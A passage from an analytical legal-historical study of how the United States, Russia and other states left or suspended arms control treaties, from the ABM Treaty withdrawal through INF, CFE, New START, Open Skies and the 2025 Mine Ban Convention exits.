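Carter and Brezhnev signed a fuller agreement, SALT II, in 1979, but the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would comply anyway, but the United States repudiated its commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. No long-term treaty on strategic offensive arms entered into force until START I in December 1994. For 17 years, the United States could have withdrawn on the ground Smith had named, but no president did. Naming the event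 in advance made an exit easier to defend, but the United States had little reason to leave in the 1970s, when Congress soon closed even the one site that the treaty allowed.

Russia later used the same device with a much clearer trigger, one that anyone could verify. In April 2000 the Duma, the lower house of its parliament, approved START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. According to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), the ratification bill listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to withdraw from START II.

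### From reinterpretation to notice

The treaty also constrained President Reagan, who wanted to develop space-based defenses after 1983. Instead of withdrawing, his administration adopted a "broad" reading of the text that allowed testing of technologies not available in 1972. *Is that Legal?* (Penney 2002) recounts that most senior members of the original American negotiating team rejected this reading. The Clinton administration later dropped that reading. George W. Bush's advisers were more candid and acknowledged that their plans would violate the treaty.

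Supporters of missile defense argued that more countries had acquired missiles since 1972 and that deterrence might not work on all of them. North Korea had fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998. In a speech on May 1, 2001, President Bush said that the most urgent threat came from a small number of missiles held by states for whom "terror and blackmail are a way of life", and that the treaty "enshrines the past". Opponents feared a new arms race. Senator Joseph Biden predicted that China would respond to American missile defenses by enlarging its arsenal, that India would respond to China, and Pakistan to India.

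Bush wanted the United States and Russia to abandon the treaty together, but Burr found no official Russian interest in doing so. In August John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States might withdraw under Article XV if the two governments did not agree on changes within months. After the September 11 attacks, the administration needed Russian cooperation, and it postponed tests that might have broken the treaty. By early November, press reports described a deal that would allow more testing and leave the treaty in place for a while.

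The administration also had a legal route short of withdrawal. On November 15, while Putin was visiting Bush in Texas, Justice Department lawyers Yoo and Delahunty (2001) advised in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* that Bush could suspend just the articles that blocked testing, with or without Russia's consent. The talks produced no such arrangement, and four weeks later Bush announced a full withdrawal.

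The American ambassador, Alexander Vershbow, delivered the notice to the Russian Foreign Ministry, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). The United States sent the same note to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, although a 1997 agreement to make them parties had never taken effect. None of these states could therefore complain, as Japan could in 2003, that a withdrawing state had not notified it.

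Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the note, in which the State Department said that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia were now cooperative. It added that since 1972 a number of states and "non-state entities" had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It concluded that these "events" jeopardized American supreme interests and required the country to build missile defenses. The note did not name these states or cite a specific missile test or date.

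The treaty ended on June 13, 2002. Two days later, the United States began building interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and it installed the first interceptor there in July 2004. The American breakout time was much longer than the notice period, so Russia had about two and a half years between the notice and the first deployed interceptor.

### Whether a growing threat is an extraordinary event

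The spread of ballistic missiles is plainly related to a treaty on defenses against them, but it is harder to call it an event. The threat had grown for years, and the State Department could have sent much the same note in 1999 or 2004. The general problem was also known before the treaty. Nixon's original plan for missile defense, in 1969, had 12 sites and was aimed partly at a small Chinese missile force that American officials expected. The United States then gave up most of that plan in exchange for the treaty. If good faith bars a state from citing dangers it knew about when it joined, a critic could argue that Washington had already accepted the risk of small missile forces in third countries.

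One good reply is that a single expected Chinese force is a smaller danger than several hostile states with missile programs, and the North Korean launch of 1998 was a specific event, even though the State Department did not cite it. The other is that the equally authentic Russian version, as in the 1963 treaty, has "circumstances" where the English has "events", and "circumstances" better fits a threat that grew slowly. Putin's reply to the notice, in English translation, describes a right to withdraw "under extraordinary circumstances".

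Bush relied heavily on September 11 in his announcement. Russian officials pointed out that the attacks had been low-tech and that a missile shield would not have stopped them. The note went further than Bush, saying it had "recently been demonstrated" that hostile groups or states would use weapons of mass destruction against the United States, but it did not explain how. The hijackers had used airliners, and the FBI later attributed the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists that autumn to an American army scientist. Bolton made the better argument that the attacks proved some enemies did not respond to deterrence. That bears directly on a treaty that depended on deterrence, but it has little to do with missiles, which terrorist groups did not have.

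The Soviet collapse is the weakest ground for withdrawal. Penney argues that it might have justified an exit in the early 1990s but no longer did by 2001. The clause has no deadline, so delay alone should not matter. It matters more that both Bush's father and Clinton had reaffirmed the treaty after the collapse. A friendlier Russia also could not have jeopardized American interests; it only gave the United States a policy reason to leave, by making the treaty less necessary. Kirgis (2001), in *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, had expected the administration to plead a fundamental change of circumstances under general treaty law, which is a far stricter test. The administration did not have to meet that test because it could use the withdrawal clause.

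The timing also suggests a change of policy. Bush had called for leaving the treaty's limits behind in May, and Bolton had raised withdrawal in August, before the September 11 attacks. In December Bush complained that the treaty "hinders our government's ability" to develop defenses, but the treaty was meant to limit those defenses. If that complaint were enough, a state could leave any treaty as soon as it wanted to do what the treaty forbade. The administration answered that outside threats had made the ban dangerous, much as Clinton had argued in 1995 that failing warheads could make a test ban dangerous. A new government can sincerely weigh an old threat differently. Nothing suggests that Bush disbelieved the threat he described, so the exit probably passes Schwelb's test of good faith, though only because the word "extraordinary" excluded very little.

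Before the United States gave notice, lawyers debated whether it could invoke the "supreme interests" clause. Their replies appeared with Kirgis's article. André de Hoogh, of the University of Groningen, recalled the American objections to North Korea's notice in 1993 and asked why the most powerful state could rely on the same words when it faced less serious security threats than a small state. David Sloss, who had taken part in the American deliberations of 1993, answered that as far as he remembered, nobody had challenged North Korea's right to judge its own interests. He said governments had applied political pressure instead, and Russia could do the same. Cédric van Assche, in Brussels, thought a court could decide whether the events cited to justify withdrawal had occurred.

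Sloss describes what governments do more accurately, but de Hoogh's point about consistency still holds. The reasons Washington gave in 2001 were no more specific than the ones it had doubted in 1993. After Washington gave notice, Kirgis warned that if Russia acquiesced, other countries might cite the American reasons as a precedent for leaving treaties with similar clauses.

### The president's power to leave

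The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but does not say who may end one. Yoo and Delahunty argued that this power belongs to the president alone, and that the president's authority to suspend a treaty does not depend on complying with international law. Under the narrower rule Penney gives, the president may end a treaty in accordance with its terms unless Congress forbids it. The courts have avoided the question. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater and other lawmakers sued President Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan. An appeals court upheld Carter, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling and ordered the case dismissed. On June 11, 2002, two days before the ABM withdrawal took effect, 32 members of the House led by Dennis Kucinich sued Bush. Judge John Bates dismissed the suit in December, holding that the members had suffered no personal injury that entitled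 them to sue and that the dispute was a political question. Congress as a body had not tried to stop the withdrawal, so no court had to decide whether Congress could forbid it.

### What followed

Russia's first response was mild. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) accepted that the treaty gave each party a right to leave and called the decision a mistake, but said that it did not threaten Russia's security because Russia had long had the means to penetrate missile defenses. The White House welcomed the statement the same day, and Secretary of State Colin Powell cited Russia's view as evidence that no arms race would follow. Putin neither endorsed nor disputed the American reasons, which is close to the acquiescence that Kirgis had in mind.

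On June 14, 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. It did not need to use the exit that the Duma had prepared, because START II had never entered into force. The treaty might have failed anyway. Russia had made its final approval depend on American ratification of related agreements, and Yoo and Delahunty thought in November 2001 that the United States was unlikely to ratify the START protocols. Still, the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty removed whatever chance remained of START II's ban on multiple warheads on land-based missiles taking effect.

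The United States and Russia continued to reduce their arsenals. According to SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, they disagreed at the end of 2001 over whether to make the next cuts by treaty or through parallel promises that were not legally binding. Russia wanted a treaty, and Bush and Putin signed a short one in Moscow on May 24, 2002, during the ABM Treaty notice period. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 and had no inspections of its own. Either party could leave on three months' notice, with no need for extraordinary events or a stated reason. New START restored the standard withdrawal clause in 2010.

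Russia objected more strongly in later years. In March 2018 Putin presented new weapons, including a heavy missile called Sarmat, a hypersonic glide vehicle called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. He described them as a response to the American withdrawal and the missile defenses that followed.

That account is only partly convincing. Soviet engineers began work on a glide vehicle in the 1980s in response to Reagan's missile defense plans, and Sarmat replaces an aging Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway. When Putin spoke, the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, against more than 1,400 deployed Russian strategic warheads. He had also said in 2001 that Russia could already get through such defenses. The link is stronger for the cruise missile and the torpedo, whose unusual routes make most sense as ways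 to avoid missile defenses, and for Sarmat's multiple warheads, which START II would have banned.

Russian planners also had to consider what the United States might build later without the treaty's limits. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a nationwide shield, since named Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In 2001 the State Department had cited threats from terrorists and smaller states to justify withdrawing, but that justification did not limit what defenses a later president could order.

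## Leaving or suspending over alleged breaches: the INF, CFE and New START treaties

Accusations of violation were central to the failure of the INF, CFE and New START treaties, whereas the United States did not accuse Russia of a breach when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Under each of these three treaties, at least one government stopped meeting its obligations while still a party. The treaties do not provide for suspension, so governments relied on general treaty law, mainly Articles 60 (material breach) and 62 (changed circumstances) of the Vienna Convention, or argued that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend.

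### Two legal routes out of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014, and later identified the weapon as the 9M729, a cruise missile fired from a truck. *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin, 2019) reports that Western officials counted nearly 100 of these missiles in four battalions by January 2019. The United States put the missile's range at up to 2,500 kilometers, while Russia put it at 480, just below the banned range. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not check either figure.

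Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty with the target missiles it used to test its defenses, with armed drones, and with the Aegis Ashore launchers in Romania and Poland, which Russia believed could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The Moscow Times (2019) lists these charges and the American denial. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the American breach began with drone tests in 1999, according to the American Society of International Law.

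President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited the Russian violation and complained that the treaty did not bind China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). On December 4 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In January 2019 Russia showed a model of the missile to foreign military attachés, but the United States and its allies refused to attend. PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, called the display a propaganda stunt but said it might have eased the crisis if it had happened two years earlier.

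On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty with immediate effect, citing Russia's material breach and customary law. The same day, it gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing extraordinary events "arising from Russia's continued noncompliance". The treaty would end unless Russia destroyed all its 9M729 missiles and launchers in that time. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Galbraith 2019) reprints both statements.

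Withdrawal and suspension each made up for a weakness in the other. Withdrawal was certain to end the treaty, but it left the United States bound until August. Suspension took effect at once and let the United States start developing missiles of the banned ranges. That was the aim, according to PISM's *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*, an analysis from a Polish research institute. But suspension under Article 60 is lawful only if the other party has committed a material breach. If a court had accepted Russia's figure for the missile's range, the American suspension would have been unlawful from the first day, but the withdrawal would have stood because it required only an American decision.

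The procedure for the suspension was also open to question, because Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice and the United States had given two. The United States could reply that it has never ratified the convention and that not every procedural step in it is customary law.

Putin announced the same day that Russia was suspending the treaty too. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, a suspension releases both sides from performing the treaty toward each other. On a strict reading, the United States was therefore demanding that Russia destroy missiles under a ban that the US suspension had lifted. The United States would presumably answer that, as the injured party, it had suspended only its own duties.

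Neither government negotiated seriously during the six months. Russia kept its missiles and the United States worked on new ones, although a US official said the country was considering only conventional weapons and had no immediate plans to deploy them. Trump's announcement in October had reportedly dismayed European governments, but by February NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, was saying that the alliance was "preparing for a world without the INF Treaty".

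The INF Treaty ended on August 2, 2019. Less than three weeks later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile against a target more than 500 kilometers away. Evans recounts Russia's argument that such speed proved bad faith. The speed is weaker evidence than Russia claimed, because the United States had said openly in February that it would develop such missiles. But the test gave some support to one of Russia's counter-charges, because it used a Mark 41 launcher. The United States had also installed Mark 41 launchers in Romania, in a different configuration, while denying that the system there could launch offensive missiles.

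### When the extraordinary event is a breach

Gromyko kept any mention of violators out of the standard withdrawal clause in 1963, but the clause still covers violations. It requires events related to the treaty's subject matter, and a violation involving a banned missile clearly meets that requirement in a missile treaty.

Under Article 60 the accused state can at least dispute the facts, but under the withdrawal clause the accuser decides whether the violation happened. This helps a government that can't publish good evidence without exposing its intelligence sources, but it also helps one with poor evidence, and Russia could have used the same clause to leave the INF Treaty over the launchers in Romania.

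The American notice mentioned only Russian noncompliance, but Trump had also cited Chinese missiles, which the treaty had never restricted. Russia shared this concern and had proposed years earlier that other countries join the treaty, but China refused. The American exit probably still meets Schwelb's requirement of good faith, because a state can have two motives for leaving, and the one in the notice was serious and had NATO's backing. Nobody can know whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had destroyed its disputed missiles. Evans thinks Russia accepted the withdrawal with little challenge because the treaty no longer served its interests either.

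In 2019 Putin promised that Russia would not deploy INF-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there, and the promise remained in place after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that in December 2021 Russia proposed a different rule, that neither it nor the United States would place such missiles abroad or within range of the other's territory. If the American account of the 9M729 was right, Russia had already fielded nearly 100 banned missiles, so its original promise had little value.

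On August 4, 2025, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared. It cited Western steps to spread such missiles, which it called a direct threat to Russia's security, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. Because the moratorium was a unilateral policy, Russia could end it by press statement, without a notice period.

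### Sixteen years of suspension under the CFE Treaty

At a summit in 1999, the members of the CFE Treaty signed an adaptation that would have replaced its limits on two Cold War blocs with limits on each country. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. President Clinton announced this condition at the end of the summit, according to the Strategic Studies Institute, a research center of the US Army. Russia ratified the adaptation, but it never entered into force.

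On July 14, 2007, Putin decreed that Russia would suspend the original CFE treaty in 150 days. The Kremlin listed six "exceptional circumstances", including the failure to ratify the adapted version, the number of NATO members in the treaty, and American forces in Bulgaria and Romania. The 150 days' notice and the list of reasons matched the treaty's requirements for withdrawal, although Russia was only suspending its participation.

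Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, sets out the legal arguments on whether a right to withdraw from a treaty includes a right to suspend it. If the law of treaties is meant to preserve treaties, a state that may withdraw should also be free to suspend, which is less damaging. But the Vienna Convention deals with suspension and withdrawal in separate articles and does not treat them as interchangeable.

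Six governments objected to Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Britain and Türkiye reserved the right to treat it as a material breach. Russia's reply was dated July 2008, nine days before its forces entered Georgia. Citing the maxim that the greater includes the lesser, Russia argued that a right to end obligations permanently must include a right to suspend them temporarily.

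The maxim is less persuasive than it sounds, because a state that withdraws gives up its rights under the treaty along with its duties, while a state that suspends may keep some of those rights. Russia stopped supplying data and admitting inspectors, but it kept its seat in the CFE treaty's Joint Consultative Group until 2015, and the NATO members kept to their own limits. Russia also had no deadline to leave or return. A withdrawal notice would have required a conference of the parties, though Russia can't fairly be accused of avoiding discussion, since it had called an extraordinary conference in June 2007.

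Russia may have chosen suspension for domestic reasons. Hollis points to a 1995 Russian law that let the president suspend a treaty in urgent cases but not end one without parliament. Russia also wanted to end inspections. Its chief of the general staff, Yuri Baluyevsky, complained to the Duma in November 2007 that the treaty let the United States constantly monitor Russian troops. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced* suggests that stopping this monitoring may have been the main aim.

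A suspending state still has one duty under Article 72, which is not to act in ways that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. Hollis asks whether this duty would have stopped Russia from exceeding its old force limits, and finds almost no state practice that would answer the question. If it would have, suspension releases a state from little more than inspections and reporting; otherwise, the state can build up its forces until a return to the limits is no longer realistic.

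The allies took almost four years to respond in kind. In November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped sending data to Russia and accepting its inspectors. They still observed the treaty's limits and met all their obligations to the other parties.

Russia finally gave notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on June 9, 2023. It cited NATO's enlargement, the unratified adaptation of the treaty and transfers of conventional arms, and called Finland's accession to NATO that April "the last straw". Most of these events were old. Finland's accession was recent, but Finland had joined because Russia invaded Ukraine, and only the requirement of good faith could have kept Russia from citing an event it had caused. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, observed that Russia also avoided discussing what the war itself meant for arms transfers and deployments.

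Russia did not use the treaty's second ground for withdrawal, a large build-up of weapons outside its limits, and no other party ever has. The University of Oslo's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* restricts that ground to increases by another party in five types of weapon. An example would be a member massing tanks just east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Russia feared deployments in Finland, but Finland was not a party, and Russia described the deployments as "probable" and in the future.

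Russia asked the Depositary to convene the conference that the CFE treaty requires after a notice of withdrawal. The conference had little to decide, because Putin had signed the law on leaving in May, before Russia gave notice. The withdrawal took effect on schedule on November 7. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that even formal membership had by then become unacceptable for Russia's security (The Moscow Times, 2023).

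NATO members responded to Russia's withdrawal by suspending the CFE treaty rather than leaving it, so that they could resume it if Russia changed course. Most of them cited changed circumstances. The United States accepted that the Russian withdrawal was "consistent with a general right" in the treaty, and no government filed an objection with the Depositary. Russia's 2007 suspension had drawn six objections, even though Russia could have reversed it at any time.

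The American position was consistent, since a full-scale invasion is a much stronger case of changed circumstances than an unratified amendment. But some allies' notes resembled Russia's 2007 note. Germany, Denmark and Iceland gave 150 days' notice, the period required for withdrawal, and borrowed the withdrawal clause's wording. Other allies' notice periods varied. The United States gave 30 days, the Czech Republic gave none, and Poland announced a suspension on June 4, 2024, that it said had begun on May 23.

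### New START without inspections

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Kacprzyk, 2023, *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*). In August 2022 Russia exempted its bases from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions gave American inspectors an unfair advantage. In November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission beyond the 45 days the treaty allows. Lawfare, an American legal publication, calls both steps violations, and the State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was not complying.

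On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. As legal grounds, the Foreign Ministry alleged a material breach by the United States, partly because of obstacles to Russian inspections, according to a copy of its statement on SeaWaves, a naval news site. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, citing Washington's "extreme degree" of hostility and its conduct over Ukraine, as Ukrainska Pravda (2023) reported. Russia promised to observe the treaty's numerical limits until it expired and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research project's website.

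The claim of changed circumstances is weak. Russia could hardly argue that its remaining duties had been radically transformed while promising to keep performing the main one. The bar on profiting from one's own breach also applied, because the invasion of Ukraine violated Russia's obligations under the UN Charter, which it owes to the United States.

The claim of material breach suited the case better, because a treaty like New START depends on inspections. But Russia would have had to prove that the United States had denied it access. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could take commercial flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

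Withdrawal would have been legally safer than suspension. Russia could have cited Ukrainian drone attacks on its strategic bomber bases. The attacks were plainly related to strategic arms, and Russia blamed them partly on Western help. But withdrawal would also have ended the limits on American forces three months after notice. By suspending, Russia could refuse inspections and withhold data while the United States stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads.

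Suspension also gave Russia something to bargain with. The Foreign Ministry said Russia could reverse the decision if Washington made good-faith efforts toward "general de-escalation", according to Interfax's *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*. The withdrawal clause is limited to events related to the treaty, but that limit does not apply to the conditions a government sets for ending a suspension, so Russia could ask for changes in American policy on Ukraine.

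The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called Russia's suspension of the treaty "legally invalid". The United States responded with countermeasures, which are temporary breaches that the law permits in order to bring a state that has committed a breach back into compliance. For example, it withheld its twice-yearly data but still observed the central limits, according to APA's *US* (2023). Countermeasures differ from suspension because the state using them accepts that the treaty still binds both sides.

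In the first weeks after Russia suspended New START, the Pentagon saw no change in Russia's strategic forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*. The warhead limit was harder to check because satellite images can show silos and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile. The State Department had already warned that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify that limit.

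The suspension lasted almost three years, until New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's limits after that date. After receiving no formal American reply, it declared that neither side was bound any longer, according to TASS.

### Open Skies, where no reason is needed

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Its withdrawal clause requires neither an extraordinary event nor an explanation, according to *Article XIII*, a Federation of American Scientists commentary on the text. A withdrawing state must give six months' notice, and the two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, must hold a conference between 30 and 60 days after receiving it.

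The United States gave notice on May 22, 2020, that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty (Frank, 2020, *An Open Question*), and left six months later. The treaty did not require it to give reasons, but it did. The Trump administration said that Russia had blocked flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and had used its own flights to study targets in American and European infrastructure (The Moscow Times, 2021). The administration had given similar reasons for leaving the INF Treaty, whose withdrawal clause required them. A government that needs its allies' support will probably explain its withdrawal whether or not the treaty requires it.

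Neither the required conference nor the dismay of European allies stopped the United States from leaving the Open Skies Treaty. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would follow, and its exit took effect that December. The other 32 members remain, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. Unlike a treaty between two states, it could survive two departures, but it lost most of its purpose when the two largest military powers left.

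### How suspension bypasses the withdrawal clause

| Treaty | State | Step | Time from announcement to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | United States | Suspension | 1 day, after a 60-day warning |
| INF | United States | Withdrawal | 6 months |
| CFE | Russia (2007) | Suspension | About 5 months |
| CFE | Russia (2023) | Withdrawal | About 5 months |
| CFE | United States | Suspension | 30 days |
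| New START | Russia | Suspension | 7 days, until Putin signed the law |
| Open Skies | United States | Withdrawal | 6 months |

Every withdrawal took the full notice period. Three of the four suspensions took effect in a month or less. Russia's 2007 suspension took longer because Russia applied the notice period from the withdrawal clause. If a treaty's notice period is meant to give other parties time to prepare, a suspension can remove most of that time. The United States did not need a treaty provision allowing a shorter wait in 2019 or 2023, because it relied on law outside the treaties.

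The general law of treaties is in principle stricter than the standard withdrawal clause, but in practice nobody made these governments prove a material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. The United States considered Russia's suspension of New START invalid, but inspections did not resume. The stricter tests would matter only if a court could apply them or if other parties penalized an unlawful suspension. After Russia suspended the CFE treaty in 2007, the NATO allies waited until 2011 to impose even a modest penalty.

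Suspension may still be worth tolerating because it leaves the treaty in place, so a later government can resume participation without a new negotiation or another Senate vote. New START's numerical limits also lasted almost three years longer than they might have if Russia had withdrawn. But Russia never resumed participation in the CFE Treaty or New START, and the INF Treaty ended on the date set in the American notice. The NATO suspensions of the CFE Treaty are still in force.

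Making withdrawal harder may also make suspension more attractive. Ukraine, for example, suspended the Mine Ban Convention in 2025, when the war prevented it from completing a withdrawal. Open Skies had the easiest exit of the treaties discussed here, and both states that left it did so openly and served their full notice. But this is only one treaty, and Russia's restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad show that a party can stop complying with part of a treaty even when it is free to leave.

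## The Mine Ban Convention withdrawals of 2025 and stricter exit rules

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 bans its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Like the Open Skies Treaty, it lets a state leave without claiming that anything extraordinary has happened. Its other exit terms are stricter. A departing state must give the other parties a full explanation and wait six months, and it can't complete its exit while it is at war.

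No state withdrew from the convention in its first 26 years in force. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal. Ukraine, which could not leave while at war, declared the convention suspended.

### No test, but a bar in wartime

Article 20 keeps the 1963 phrase "exercising its national sovereignty" but drops the references to extraordinary events and supreme interests. A withdrawing state must explain "the reasons motivating this withdrawal". This duty is wider than the one in the standard clause, which only requires a state to describe the events that endangered it, so a government leaving the mine ban should also explain why it wants the weapon back.

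Withdrawal takes effect six months after the Depositary, the UN Secretary-General, receives the notice. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. Only the end of the period counts, although *Relvastuskontrollilepingutest lahkumine rahvusvahelises õiguses* (Pihlak, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, describes the rule as a requirement to stay out of armed conflict for the whole six months. A state that gave notice in early January could leave in July even if it had fought a short war in March, but not if it had been invaded in late June and was still fighting.

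The wartime rule comes from humanitarian law. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* cites parallel rules in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their 1977 protocols. Each government keeps a limit on missile defenses because the other does, but the mine ban mainly protects civilians, who need it whether or not the enemy has signed. They need it most in wartime, when armies also most want mines, so a ban that a state could drop when attacked would cover little more than peacetime.

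Mines also continue to harm people after the fighting ends. They and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, including 5,078 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). In Syria, casualties rose by more than half as people returned to contaminated land, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

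Governments have not always accepted such strict terms. Pihlak notes that many states joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, on chemical and biological weapons, with a reservation that limited their promise to not using the weapons first. The Mine Ban Convention forbids reservations, so a party may not lay anti-personnel mines even if its enemy does.

The 2017 nuclear ban treaty combines the wartime rule with the standard supreme-interests clause and twelve months' notice. An invasion is the clearest case of an event that jeopardizes supreme interests, but it also stops a withdrawal from taking effect. A member that wanted a nuclear deterrent would have to give notice at least a year before the war it feared, when its claim to be in extraordinary danger would be harder to believe. The drafters may well have wanted this, since a nuclear weapons ban that members could leave in an emergency would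 achieve little. But because each member judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy, the notice period and the wartime rule provide nearly all the restraint.

### Six withdrawals

Lithuania first used these terms to leave another treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Its withdrawal clause is identical to that of the Mine Ban Convention. According to Pihlak, Lithuania gave notice on September 6, 2024, and left on March 6, 2025. Lithuania said that it had joined in the hope that the whole region, especially Russia, would join too, and that after Russia's invasion of Ukraine it needed every available means of defense.

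Twelve days after Lithuania's exit took effect, the defense ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Convention too (Estonia, 2025). Latvia's parliament approved the exit on April 16 by 66 votes to 14, with opposition from two parties, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Estonia's parliament followed on June 4. Later that month, Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18, and the lower house of Poland's parliament did so by 413 to 15.

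The *Final report* (2025) from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's December meeting lists the date each withdrawing state gave notice. Each withdrawal took effect exactly six months later.

| State | Notice | Effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 | Russia's war; freedom to choose its means of defense |
| Latvia | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 | Russia's war; no substitute for mines |
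| Lithuania | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 | Russian threat; mines slow and deter an invader |
| Finland | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 | Readiness for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 | Disadvantage against enemies that use mines |

Lithuania gave the longest explanation, which the UN circulated as *Lithuania* (2025). It called Russia an "existential threat" to its neighbors and said mines would channel and slow an invading force, reinforce other barriers, and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It added that Ukraine's membership in the convention had not stopped Russia from heavily mining Ukrainian land.

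In the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), the Latvian government noted that it had complied with the convention for 20 years and finished destroying its mine stocks in 2010. It said no alternative could replace what mines added to its defenses. In the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), Estonia called its decision to withdraw a "limited and proportionate response". In the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), Poland blamed both Russia and Belarus and said hostile states could exploit its "legal and moral restraint".

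Finland wrote a single paragraph in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025). It listed the general aims of its foreign policy, mentioned a "deteriorated security policy situation" and said it wanted to reintroduce mines, but did not name Russia.

Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention.

The other parties did not dispute the five states' right to leave. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they noted the withdrawals "with regret" and called them a setback, but recorded that the five were exercising their sovereignty under Article 20. Pierini (2025), writing for Finabel, a European military cooperation body, argues that national security is not a sufficient legal justification for leaving. The convention's text does not appear to support this, since it requires a state to explain its reasons but sets no standard for them.

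In November 2024, before any of the five had announced an exit, the International Committee of the Red Cross told the parties' review conference that "there can be no justification" for using a weapon with such indiscriminate and lasting effects. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to "recommit" to ending the use of mines, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). He also asked those that had left to rejoin quickly, as Diena.lt's *JT* reported, but none has done so. The British demining charity MAG regretted the exits too, but acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbors.

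### What the explanations and the six months achieved

Four of the five explanations were more detailed than the notices states have given under the standard clause. The Baltic states and Poland named the threat, while the American note of 2001 on the ABM Treaty did not name the countries whose missiles it described. Lithuania also explained how it expected mines to work. The broader wording of Article 20 probably encouraged this detail, but these governments were also writing to allies and donors whose goodwill they needed.

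Finland's paragraph shows that requiring a "full" explanation guarantees little. The paragraph might not even have met the standard clause, which would have required Finland to identify an extraordinary event. No institution judges whether an explanation is complete, and the December meeting only "took note" of what the five withdrawing states had said.

The longer explanations had gaps as well. Estonia told the other parties in June that leaving would send "a clear message" from the countries on Russia's border. Its foreign minister said much the same when parliament voted, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry, but Estonia's formal notice left this motive out. None of the five gave evidence that anti-personnel mines would make a difference, and Estonia called their usefulness an "assumption". In Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się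 z kluczowego traktatu* (2026), Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complains that during Poland's withdrawal nobody presented data showing that such mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine.

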